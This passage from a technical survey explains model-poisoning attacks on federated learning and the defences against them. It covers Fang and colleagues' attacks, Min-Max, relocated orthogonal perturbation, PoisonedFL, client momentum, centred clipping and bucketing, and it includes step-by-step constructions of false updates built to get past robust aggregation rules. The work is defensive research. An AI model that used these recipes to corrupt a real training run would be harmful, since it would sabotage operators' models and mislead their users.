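The attack works only if honest updates disagree enough. In the seven-client example, with honest values from 0.8 to 1.2, the search starts at 1.37 and fails at every step, because even an update of 0 is too far from the honest cluster. Krum does accept 0.81, but that value is not of the form −λs. In the million-parameter example, each honest update has a signal of length 0.1 and noise of length 1, so an update of zero is closer to every honest client than the honest clients are to each other. Krum would accept it, and the attacker can go well past zero in the reverse direction.

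**Trimmed mean and median.** Fang and colleagues give an exact solution for attacking the trimmed mean. If a parameter would otherwise rise, the attacker sends any f numbers below the smallest honest value. If it would fall, the attacker sends any f numbers above the largest. The server drops f values at each end, so it removes all the false values and the f honest values at the opposite end, then averages the rest. To avoid standing out, the attacker draws the false values at random between the honest extreme and either half or double that value. Fang and colleagues use the same attack on the median.

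### How much the attacker has to see

As in the seven-client example, an attacker targeting the median needs to know only the sign of the honest change in each parameter. The same is true of the trimmed mean. The attacker needs the honest minimum and maximum only to make its values look plausible, in case the server also checks for outliers.

Against Krum, it also needs the distances between honest updates, which determine how far it can go before an honest update scores better.

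An attacker with partial knowledge estimates each of these quantities from the updates that its own f clients would have sent honestly.

| Quantity | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each parameter | Sign of the aggregate without the attack | Sign of the average of its own f updates |
| Smallest and largest honest value | Read from the honest updates | Its own average, minus or plus three to four standard deviations |
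| Updates that Krum will compare | All n − f honest updates | Its own f updates stand in for them |
| Honest average x̄ | Computed from all honest updates | Average of its own f updates |

The estimated signs are often wrong. If a parameter's honest average is 0.1 standard deviations from zero, the average of 20 updates has the right sign 67% of the time. For a neural network trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues found that 72% of the signs were correct with 50 clients and 76% with 100. With 100 clients, the attacker therefore pushes the other 24% of parameters in the same direction as the honest clients. These mistakes probably matter less than their number suggests, because they are most common where the honest average is close to zero.

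For Krum, the attacker runs the rule on its own f honest updates plus one false update and searches for a λ at which Krum selects the false one. The search may fail because this small simulation has no other false updates close to it. If so, the attacker adds copies of the false update one at a time, repeating the search after each, until Krum selects a false update.

### Simulating the server's rule

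Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned this approach into a general method for any rule the attacker knows. The false update is x̄ + γp with a fixed direction p, as in Min-Max, but the attacker searches for the γ that moves the aggregate furthest from x̄. To find it, the attacker tries successive values of γ, each time running the server's rule on the honest updates plus f copies of the false one.

What counts as success depends on the rule:

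- For Krum, the rule must return the false update, and the attacker takes the largest γ for which it does.
- For Multi-Krum, all f copies must be among the selected updates. This maximises their weight in the average and leaves the fewest places for honest updates.
- For the trimmed mean and median, no update is accepted or rejected as a whole, so the attacker directly maximises the distance between the aggregate and x̄.

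They attack Bulyan in the same way as Multi-Krum, because deviations spread over all the parameters also get past its second step.

In the million-parameter example, an attacker gains from knowing the aggregation rule. Min-Max, which does not use the rule, allows a shift of 1. An attacker who knows that the server uses Multi-Krum can increase the shift to 1.27, the most that Krum's scores permit, and the step along the honest direction falls from −0.15 to −0.22.

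### Why the halving search falls short

An attacker that halves its deviation until Krum accepts it ends up somewhere between half the largest acceptable value and the full value. In the same example, the shift would end up between 0.64 and 1.27, depending on where the search started. Under Multi-Krum, the step would be between −0.06 and −0.22. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the same search as in Min-Max, which continues after the first success and ends close to the largest acceptable value.

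They also let the attacker choose a direction, whereas Fang and colleagues always use the signs. This choice can affect accuracy more than the search does. Against Krum on MNIST, with partial knowledge, moving against the signs of the honest average lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while moving directly against the honest average raised it by 4.7 points. Krum probably accepted only a γ smaller than the length of the average, which would make the false update a shortened copy of the honest average. Averaging had removed most of the noise that a single client's update, Krum's usual choice, would have contained.

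Against Multi-Krum and Bulyan, Fang and colleagues reuse the attack on Krum, which aims to get one false update selected, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try to get all the false updates selected.

The comparison is inexact because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe their version of the older attack as starting from the honest average instead of the received global model. If Krum accepts everything within a certain distance of the honest average, that change should help the older attack, because it uses the whole distance to move against the signs.

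For the trimmed mean, a better search cannot explain the improvement, because Fang and colleagues' attack is already optimal for directed deviation. If the newer attack moves against the signs with a large γ, all the false values lie beyond the honest extremes and the server computes the same aggregate as it would under the older attack. Yet on MNIST, where the signs were the best direction, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a loss of 11.0 points for their attack and 1.8 for the older one. The gap presumably comes from how they ran the two attacks.

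The direction does matter on CIFAR-10, where the most harmful choice was to lower every parameter in proportion to its standard deviation, regardless of which way the honest clients were moving it. By the directed deviation goal, this attack is weaker than the older one in any single round, because it pushes many parameters in the direction the honest clients are moving them. It did far more damage over all of training (45.8 points against 15.8), probably because it pushes each parameter the same way in every round, while the signs of the honest updates keep changing.

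### Attacks on a defence's own checks

Simulating a rule can also reveal an attack that needs no search. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence in which the server computes the aggregate with and without each update, then removes the f updates that most increase the error or loss on a small validation set. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack it by sending enormous vectors. If the server computes the aggregates with Multi-Krum, it discards these vectors both times, so every update appears to have almost the same effect. The defence then has no basis for choosing which updates to remove, and it keeps some of the enormous ones.

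In their tests, a trimmed-mean version of the defence fell to the level of random guessing. That would happen if the server took a plain average of the remaining updates. But Fang and colleagues have the server apply a robust rule to those updates, and a trimmed mean would discard the enormous values. So the attack shows that the check fails, but not that the whole defence does.

If the attacker has to guess the aggregation rule, the damage depends on its guess. In Fang and colleagues' tests with partial knowledge, false updates built against Krum also did some harm to the trimmed mean and median, but those built against the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum because they were too far from the honest updates. Their values lie three to four standard deviations from the mean, an average squared shift of about 12σ² per parameter, while Krum accepts at most 1.6σ² with 100 clients, 20 of them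 Byzantine.

### Current practice

Recent papers keep the direction of inner product manipulation and search for the best scale. Gaucher and colleagues have the Byzantine clients send (1 − τ)x̄ and search for the best τ. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) choose τ in each round to maximise the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* uses the same distance to tune the attack. Since (1 − τ)x̄ equals x̄ − τx̄, this is the tailored attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr with the reversed average as its direction.

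Such a search needs both the honest updates and the aggregation rule, and some papers give the attacker this knowledge even when their own setting would not allow it. Xiang and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients cannot observe honest clients' messages, but their simulated attackers use the honest average. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for decentralised learning, gives the attacker every honest update of the round and runs Fang and colleagues' attack against a substitute copy of the defence. The stated aim is to test against the strongest published attacks rather than the weaker versions that the defence's communication pattern would permit.

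Even a tuned reversal is not always the most harmful attack. Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and gave each client only two of the ten classes. With median aggregation and no privacy noise, inner product manipulation left accuracy at 57.2% and *A Little Is Enough* left it at 48.0%. The most damaging attack, in which all the Byzantine clients copied the updates of a single honest client, left it at 37.5%.

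## Attacks that use the history of training

Krum, the median and the other rules described so far process each round separately. They limit how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but the attacker can push it in the same direction in every round.

Suppose 25 clients send updates whose noise has standard deviation σ in some parameter, and the five Byzantine ones each add 0.5σ to theirs. This shifts the mean by 0.1σ, less than the roughly 0.18σ that honest noise moves it. But over 100 rounds the shifts add up to 10σ, while the noise partly cancels and reaches only about 1.8σ.

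*Byzantines can also Learn from History* tests this effect directly by running *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with the sign of the shift reversed every other round. The model trained normally, even though the shifts were as large as in the unaltered attack. In that attack, the average cosine similarity between one round's shift and the next was 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The direction hardly changes because the attacker computes it from the standard deviations of the honest clients' updates, which vary slowly.

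The damage an attack does in one round is a poor guide to the damage it does over a whole training run. A search for the most harmful scale in each round, like the one Xiang and colleagues use, can miss an attack that does less damage per round but keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

### Why rules without memory fail

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no rule without memory can solve the problem, even if all clients have the same data. The theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same if the updates are shuffled among clients in each round, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

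The proof compares two situations that look alike to such an algorithm. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and there are 100 clients.

- In the first situation, everyone is honest. Each client sends −x in most rounds, but with a probability of 1 in 30 it sends −x + 5.5. The average update is −x + 0.18, so the best model is 0.18.
- In the second, 20 clients are Byzantine. The 80 honest ones always send −x, so the best model is 0. In each round, a few of the Byzantine clients, as many as chance would have produced in the first situation, send −x + 5.5, and the rest send −x.

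The server receives the same mixture of numbers in both situations, with about three large values per round. If it ignores who sent them, it ends up with the same model in both, and in at least one of them that model is at least 0.09 away from the best one, however long training lasts. In general, the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount of order (f/n) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of an honest update and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

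The Byzantine clients in this proof need only the current model and a rough estimate of the noise in honest updates, and they work without access to any honest update.

A server that tracks what each client sent can tell the two situations apart. In the first situation, each client has sent the large value about twice after 60 rounds. In the second, each Byzantine client has sent it about ten times and the other 80 clients have never sent it. This works only if the same clients stay Byzantine throughout training. If the attacker could control different clients in each round, the theorem would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

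### Client momentum

Their remedy has each client do the remembering. Instead of its latest gradient g, client i sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1).

With β = 0.9, an exponential moving average reaches back about ten rounds. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model changes little in the meantime, averaging multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is about 23% at β = 0.9 and 7% at β = 0.99. A constant bias does not shrink, so it becomes easier to spot.

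In the million-parameter example, an attacker could shift its updates by 1, the length of the honest noise, and Multi-Krum's step along the honest direction fell from 0.10 to −0.15. With momentum at β = 0.9, the attacker can shift its updates by only 0.23, and the step is 0.04. At β = 0.99, the step is 0.08.

The server cannot get the same benefit by averaging its own past aggregates, because shuffling the clients would leave those aggregates unchanged and the theorem would still apply. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with client momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient shrinks towards zero as training goes on, provided the clients have similar data. Lasting differences between clients' data do not average out over time.

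### Centred clipping

The same work introduced a rule that uses the server's own memory. Centred clipping starts from the previous round's aggregate, v, and limits how far each client can pull the new one away from it:

new aggregate = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance τ of v. If the update is further away, the server shortens its difference from v to length τ. Each client can therefore move the aggregate by at most τ/n.

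In the seven-client example, suppose the previous aggregate was 1.0 and the clipping radius τ is 0.3. The honest values, from 0.8 to 1.2, are within the radius, so the server leaves them unchanged. It clips each −100 to a deviation of −0.3 from the previous aggregate, and the new aggregate is 0.91. If the previous aggregate had been 0, the server would have clipped the honest values too, and the new aggregate would have been only 0.13. The rule therefore needs to start near the honest values or have several rounds to get there.

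The guarantee is loose. It covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, and at that share it allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. The rule did much better in tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Combined with client momentum, it nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack, both against *A Little Is Enough* with five Byzantine clients and against inner product manipulation with eleven.

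### An attack on the reference point

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* attributes part of this success to the attacks starting from the current honest average, while the server measures distances from the previous aggregate.

Suppose the honest average lies 0.8 from the previous aggregate, and the attacker adds a shift of 0.6 at right angles to that difference. The false update is then at distance 1 from the previous aggregate. With τ = 0.1, the server keeps a tenth of this difference, which has a component of 0.08 towards the honest average and only 0.06 in the direction of the attack. If the attacker instead adds its shift to the previous aggregate, the whole 0.1 can go in the direction of the attack.

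Clipping also takes no account of direction. It treats all updates at the same distance from the reference point alike. The paper's attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, uses both weaknesses. Its attacker, which tracks the honest clients' momentum, builds the false update in four steps:

1. It picks a target between the previous aggregate v and the current honest average m̄, namely λv + (1 − λ)m̄.
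2. It takes a vector of ones, removes the part that points along the target, and scales what is left to length 1. This gives a direction p at right angles to the target.
3. It combines p with the target's own direction q, also of length 1, at a chosen angle θ: Δ = sin θ · p + cos θ · q. At 90°, Δ is simply p.
4. It sends zΔ + ρv + (1 − ρ)m̄, where z sets the size of the shift and ρ sets its starting point.

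The defaults are λ = 0.9, θ = 90°, z = 1 and ρ = 1, so the attack starts from the previous aggregate. With two parameters and a target of (3, 4), the part of (1, 1) at right angles to the target is (0.16, −0.12), which scales to (0.8, −0.6). If the target moves to (3.1, 3.9) in the next round, the direction becomes (0.78, −0.62). Since the vector of ones never changes and the target moves slowly, the shifts point in nearly the same direction every round. Client momentum is a defence that weakens other attacks, but it helps this one accumulate by making the target move even more slowly.

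The researchers trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and gave all clients similar data. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent.

| Server's rule | Attack | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, τ = 1 | *A Little Is Enough* | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| | Inner product manipulation | 68.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| | Relocated perturbation | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
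| Centred clipping, τ = 0.1 | *A Little Is Enough* | 40.7 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| | Inner product manipulation | 64.9 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| | Relocated perturbation | 20.3 | 39.8 | 64.8 |
| Trimmed mean | *A Little Is Enough* | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| | Inner product manipulation | 85.0 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
| | Relocated perturbation | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |

Momentum largely defeats the older attacks but not the new one. Without momentum, a single Byzantine client among the 25 running the new attack reduced the accuracy of centred clipping with τ = 1 to 60.4%, while *A Little Is Enough* left it at 87.0%. With momentum at β = 0.9, the single client did little harm.

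The fixed radius may explain why more momentum barely helps at τ = 1. Suppose all the honest updates lie within the radius, so the server doesn't clip them. The five Byzantine clients push the aggregate sideways by up to τ each, and the 20 honest ones pull it back in proportion to how far it has drifted. These effects balance when the drift reaches 5τ/20, or 0.25τ, however little noise the honest updates contain. *Learning from History* calls for a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1 − β. A server that used τ = 1 at β = 0.9 should then use 0.1 at β = 0.99, which raises accuracy under the attack from 46.2% to 64.8%. But when clients held different data, centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99 failed to converge even with no attacker.

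Measuring angles would not expose the attack either. At τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the false updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous aggregate, compared with only 0.07 for the honest average. The damage depends heavily on the angle the attacker chooses. Against centred clipping at β = 0.9, accuracy was 68.3% when the attack pushed directly against the target, 46.2% at a right angle and 40.4% at 120°.

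The attack loses little effectiveness if the attacker never sees the honest updates. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, the formula uses only the previous aggregate. The attacker's clients can compute this by dividing the last change in the global model by the learning rate, provided they receive the model in consecutive rounds. This version left centred clipping at 40.1% for β = 0.9 and 57.0% for β = 0.99, compared with 46.2% and 49.3% for the default in the same tests.

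The paper proposes sequential clipping as a defense against its own attack. The server sorts clients by how similar their momentum is to the previous aggregate, then forms random buckets that each mix similar and dissimilar clients. It clips the buckets' averages one after another and moves the reference point after each, so an attacker can no longer predict the reference point the server will use to clip its update. The paper reports near-normal accuracy against its own attack, but sequential clipping is weaker when several Byzantine clients land in one bucket.

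### Other attackers that use the past

Attackers with partial knowledge can use history to make up for some of what they cannot see. In *OBLIVION*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the attacker estimates the honest average from its own clients and smooths that estimate over past rounds, weighting the current round according to how many of its clients the server picked. The attacker also concentrates its changes on the parameters that matter most to the model. Together, the two techniques raised the damage of existing attacks by up to 39.2%.

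In the million-parameter example, an attacker with ten clients would cut the error in its estimate from 0.32 to about 0.1 by also averaging over ten rounds, provided the direction of the honest updates stayed the same.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attacker that sees only the global models it receives and uses past global updates to predict what the server will do with its contribution. The attack targets models that clients keep adapting after deployment. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* describes an attack that keeps malicious updates consistent over many rounds without using honest updates.

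### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in their work on bucketing, all Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client in every round. The server can't filter out the copies without also discarding the honest client's update, because they are identical to it. In the Fashion-MNIST test by Xiang and colleagues, this attack did the most damage to the median.

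If five honest clients send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, which average 1, and two Byzantine clients both copy −3, the mean of the seven values is −0.14, the median is −1, and Krum returns −3 because the three equal values have the lowest score. The copies raise the share of clients sending −3 from one fifth to three sevenths, and the median and Krum end up further from the honest average than the mean does.

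The attack works only if the copied client differs from the honest average in the same way every round, as it does when clients hold different data. If their data are similar, the difference is only random noise, which changes each round and largely cancels over time.

The attacker needs to see all the honest updates to choose the best client to copy. In the attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, it watches them for about one pass through the training data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and then copies the client whose updates lie furthest along that direction. After that, it needs only that client's update each round, but it must get it before its own update is due.

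The experiments on this attack used MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. In one version the clients held similar data, and in the other each client held images of only a few digits. The last column gives the results for the few-digit version with bucketing.

| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
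| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

### Bucketing

Bucketing is the random pairing that recovered accuracy for Krum and the median when nobody was attacking. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies its rule to the averages. For example, a bucket that contains −3 and 5 has an average of 1, so neither client's update looks unusual. On average, the squared distance between the averages of two honest buckets is 1/s of the squared distance between two honest updates.

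The drawback of bucketing is that one Byzantine client can spoil a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can rise by a factor of s. With 25 clients in pairs there are 13 buckets, and five Byzantine clients can spoil up to five of them, or 38%. The proof for bucketing with Krum requires a share below 25%, so it doesn't cover Krum's gain in the table, but the median's gain is covered because its limit is almost half.

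*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that the reduction in distance from bucketing holds only on average over random shuffles. A shuffle may pair −3 with −1 and 3 with 5, which leaves buckets at −2 and 4, still far apart. Byzantine clients that can wait for such a round have their best chance to do damage then. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no random draw.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough to defend against *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation when clients held different data. Bucketing reduces the lasting differences between clients that momentum does not remove.

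### Remembering clients that come and go

Defences based on history need the server to see the same clients repeatedly. Hospitals that take part in every round meet this requirement, but phones often don't. In the FEMNIST experiment of *Back to the Drawing Board*, the server made 25,000 picks from 34,000 clients, so clients took part less than once on average, too rarely for the server to average each client's updates over time.

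*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) covers cases in between, where clients return often enough for their past momentum to be useful. The server reuses the last momentum it received from each absent client. Reusing old momentum could introduce errors, but in a test with 20 clients and no attacker, the method did better than standard ones whether the clients' data was similar or different. A rival method that clips changes in momentum did worst in the same test and needed careful tuning of its clipping radius.

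Picking a few clients at a time also creates a risk that grows with the number of rounds. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random each round, the chance that at least five of the ten are Byzantine, so that n > 2f fails for that round, is about 2.5%. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 92%. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) analyses this growing risk and recommends defences that take past rounds into account. It also distinguishes violating this condition from failing to learn, since the model may recover from one bad round.

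Other recent defences keep a record of each participant's behaviour. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), on decentralised learning, each user checks some of its neighbours in every round and keeps a trust score for each, because checks on a single round miss patterns that develop over time. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) also argues for keeping a history, but cites work on malicious clients that disconnect and rejoin with a new strategy. If a returning client can get a new identity, the server can't connect it to its bad record and must again judge it on a single round.

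## How much knowledge of the honest updates adds

A fully informed attacker's best attack does at least as much damage as a less informed attacker's best attack. The difference has to be measured, preferably in experiments that hold the number of Byzantine clients fixed and change only what the attacker sees. The figures that Fang and colleagues published in 2019 and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr in 2021 still show what a given attack gains from more information, but stronger attacks have appeared since, and some of them use less information.

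### Noise, flipped labels and estimated updates

Fang and colleagues trained models with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. The clients' data differed moderately. For MNIST, about half of the images of each digit went to one group of ten clients. The table gives the percentage of test images that the trained model misclassified, for a linear classifier on MNIST and a neural network on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from cancer patients.

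| Data | Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 14 | 13 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| | Median | 13 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST | Krum | 29 | 30 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 20 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

On MNIST, noise and flipped labels barely affect the robust rules. On CH-MNIST, flipped labels noticeably harm Krum and the trimmed mean, though much less than the crafted updates do.

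The noise attacker sees the updates of all 100 clients, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws its false values from that distribution. This knowledge adds little to the attack because the false values fall on both sides of the honest average and mostly cancel. The label-flipping attack requires no knowledge of other clients.

Fang and colleagues ran the same comparison on five combinations of data and model, with three aggregation rules on each. In the median case, the partial-knowledge attack raised the error 13 percentage points more than the stronger of the two simple attacks did, and full knowledge added 4 more. Full knowledge added over 10 points only once, for the trimmed mean on MNIST, where it raised the error from 23% to 52%.

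An attack on the trimmed mean only needs to place its false values beyond the honest extremes. An attacker with partial knowledge can usually do this, but it often gets the sign of a parameter's honest change wrong. These sign errors therefore probably account for most of the 29 points.

Full knowledge can also matter more if the operator keeps the best model from the whole run instead of the last one. For a neural network trained on MNIST with median aggregation, that policy cut the error under the partial-knowledge attack from 28% to 11%, but left it at 32% under the full-knowledge attack. With Krum, the policy made little difference under either attack.

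Knowledge helps little when the attacker can't use it. Fang and colleagues also tried a data-poisoning attack whose attacker knew every client's training data. Computing its 240 poisoned examples took ten days on a graphics processor, and they raised the error from 10% to 16% when one computer trained on all the data. In federated learning, the attacker could place them only on its own clients, and the error rose by at most two points with Krum and one point with the trimmed mean or median. On the same data, model poisoning with partial knowledge raised Krum's error from 23% to 85%.

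### The same attack with and without the honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made a closer comparison using a tailored attack, which searches for the largest shift that a known aggregation rule accepts. They ran it both with knowledge of all the honest updates and with only the updates that the Byzantine clients would have sent if they were honest. Byzantine clients made up 20% of clients. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points. In the first CIFAR-10 setting, all 50 clients took part in every round, and in the second, the server picked ten of the 50. For FEMNIST, it picked 60 of 3,400.

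| Rule | CIFAR-10, all 50: known | Unknown | CIFAR-10, 10 of 50: known | Unknown | FEMNIST: known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 30.0 | 2.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 35.3 | 22.2 | 14.4 | 78.8 | 57.1 |
| Bulyan | 45.6 | 34.6 | 28.8 | 27.9 | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 24.3 | 20.1 |
| Median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 20.3 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 18.2 |

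These figures come from the paper's tables, which sometimes disagree with its text. For Krum on FEMNIST, the text gives 1.9 points for the weakest attacker, but the best attack at that level of knowledge scores 8.0 in the table.

The full comparison covers seven aggregation rules on five combinations of data and model, with the server not subsampling clients for CIFAR-10. Seeing the honest updates added less than one point in 19 of the 35 cases, and in two of those 19 the less informed attacker did slightly or clearly better. It added more than ten points in six cases.

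These figures are noisy because each is the average of only three training runs, and every run started with a new random model and a new split of the data. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, the Min-Max attack had a larger impact without the honest updates (26.8 points) than with them (16.9 points). Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to chance, which suggests that chance can also produce a gap of several points in the expected direction.

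The other problem is that a model can't get worse than guessing. Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.5% without an attack, so an impact of 43.6 points leaves 9.9%, about what guessing among ten classes achieves. The attacker without the honest updates reduced accuracy almost as much. The two attacks may have differed a good deal in strength, but this test could not show it.

### Why a few clients are often enough

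When clients hold similar data, the attacker's own clients are a fair sample of the honest ones, but how good that sample is depends on what the attacker needs to estimate. In the example with a million parameters, each honest update has a signal of length 0.1 and noise of length 1, and ten of the 50 clients are Byzantine. If the attacker averages its ten updates to estimate the honest direction, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with the true direction. Averaging all 40 honest updates would give 0.53. If the attacker needs the standard deviation of each parameter, ten updates give a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true vector, and 40 would give 0.99.

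This would explain why seeing the honest updates added only 0.8 points against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations gave the most harmful direction against most rules. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also small on Purchase (23.4 versus 22.2 points against the trimmed mean), where the most harmful direction was the reversed average. Clients there trained on batches of 500 examples, which carry about a quarter of the noise of the 32-example batches that Fang and colleagues mostly used. An attacker may be able to estimate the honest average well enough from ten or twenty such updates.

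The sample gets worse when the attacker has fewer clients in the round. If ten of 50 clients are Byzantine and the server picks ten clients per round, it picks two Byzantine clients on average and exactly one in about 27% of rounds. A single update gives no estimate of the spread. Against Krum on CIFAR-10, the advantage of seeing the honest updates grew from 0.5 to 18.2 points. Part of that growth occurs because neither attacker now reduces the model to guessing, which leaves more room for a difference between them.

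Heterogeneity can make the sample unrepresentative. The average FEMNIST client has 227 images across 62 classes, fewer than four per class, all written by one person. A dozen such clients may not resemble the other 48 in the round.

A bad estimate of the honest updates weakens an attack on Krum more than an attack on the other rules. Suppose the five honest clients again send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but the two Byzantine clients hold unusual data and would honestly have sent 0.2 and 0.4. The attacker estimates that the honest average is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sends 0.2 twice. The median becomes 0.9, which is as low as a fully informed attacker could make it. Krum rejects the two false values because they are far from the rest, and returns the honest 0.9. If the attacker had known the honest updates, it would have sent 0.81 and Krum would have returned that value.

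Krum selects a single update, so an attack on it either gets the false update selected or does nothing in that round. Under the median or trimmed mean, a misjudged update still takes up a place in the sorted list. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr add that rules other than Krum average in some honest updates whatever the attacker knows, which limits the damage both with and without knowledge of the honest updates and narrows the gap between the two cases.

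The large gap for Multi-Krum on FEMNIST has a different cause. Without the honest updates, the damage from the tailored attack fell from 78.8 to 57.1 points, but Min-Max, which doesn't use the aggregation rule, did 79.5 points of damage with or without them. An attacker who knew neither the honest updates nor the rule thus did slightly more damage than the tailored attack did with both. The 21.7-point loss is specific to the tailored attack, and an attacker who could choose between the two attacks would have lost nothing by not knowing the honest updates.

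### PoisonedFL

In 2025, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* introduced *PoisonedFL*, an attack that assumes even less knowledge. Its attacker registers fake clients that hold no data, sees only the successive global models, and doesn't know the aggregation rule.

The attack rests on the observation that a trained model stops working if its parameters move far enough in almost any direction. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find out which way the honest clients are heading. Before it starts, it picks +1 or −1 at random for each parameter and keeps this vector of signs, s, for the rest of training. Each round then goes as follows:

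1. The attacker computes the last change in the global model, g, and scales its own previous false update to the same length as g.
2. It subtracts the scaled update from g. What remains is a rough estimate of the honest clients' contribution. The attacker drops the signs and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector v.
3. Every fake client sends c · ‖g‖ · v, with the signs in s.

Suppose there are two parameters and s is (+1, −1). The global model last changed by (4, 3), which has length 5, and the previous false update was (6, −8). Scaled to length 5, that update is (3, −4), and subtracting it from the global change leaves (1, 7). So v is (0.14, 0.99), and with c = 1 each fake client sends (0.7, −4.9). This false update is largest in the parameter that the honest clients seem to be changing most, and its length scales with that of the last global change.

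The factor c, which starts at 8, controls how aggressive the attack is. The attacker looks back over 50 rounds and counts how many parameters moved in the direction set by s. If the server has been discarding the false updates, about half should match by chance. If the count is not significantly above half at the 1% level, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5. With a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to keep c unchanged, so the attacker can detect even a small influence on the model.

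An attacker using PoisonedFL gets some information about honest updates from the global models, but one round late. This is less information than the attackers that Fang and colleagues call partially informed have, since those attackers also have genuine training data.

### Attacks that cancel themselves

The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* offers a reason why better-informed attacks do worse. Using MNIST and the trimmed mean, it tracks the share of parameters whose direction in the false update reverses from one round to the next. Fang and colleagues' attack, which had access to every honest update, reversed about 10% of parameters per round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

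That attack always pushes against the honest clients' updates, whose direction is mostly noise once the model is nearly trained, so the attack often reverses. Suppose it moves a parameter one unit per round and reverses at random 40% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter is typically about 39 units from its start. If the attack never reversed and the honest clients did not pull the parameter back, it would be 1,000 units away.

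Cancellation doesn't explain every weak result. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* found that the shifts in *A Little Is Enough* point in nearly the same direction every round, yet that attack hardly raised the error in the PoisonedFL experiments. Its shift of 0.74 standard deviations may have been too small for those settings.

The experiments added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones (n = 1,440, f = 240), and the server picked a tenth of the clients each round. Five rival attacks saw all the honest updates, and two of them also knew the aggregation rule. The table gives the error in per cent, and each row includes the best of these five attacks.

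| Data | Rule | No attack | Best informed attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.8 | 75.3 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 6.8 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 53.5 | 90.0 |
| Purchase | Multi-Krum | 11.1 | 17.0 | 73.6 |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |

In the last row PoisonedFL does 16 points worse than Fang and colleagues' attack, so a fixed direction is not always better than an informed one. In the other rows PoisonedFL does much better, and this doesn't depend on a lucky choice of direction, since six random sign vectors on CIFAR-10 all gave errors between 80% and 90% against three defences.

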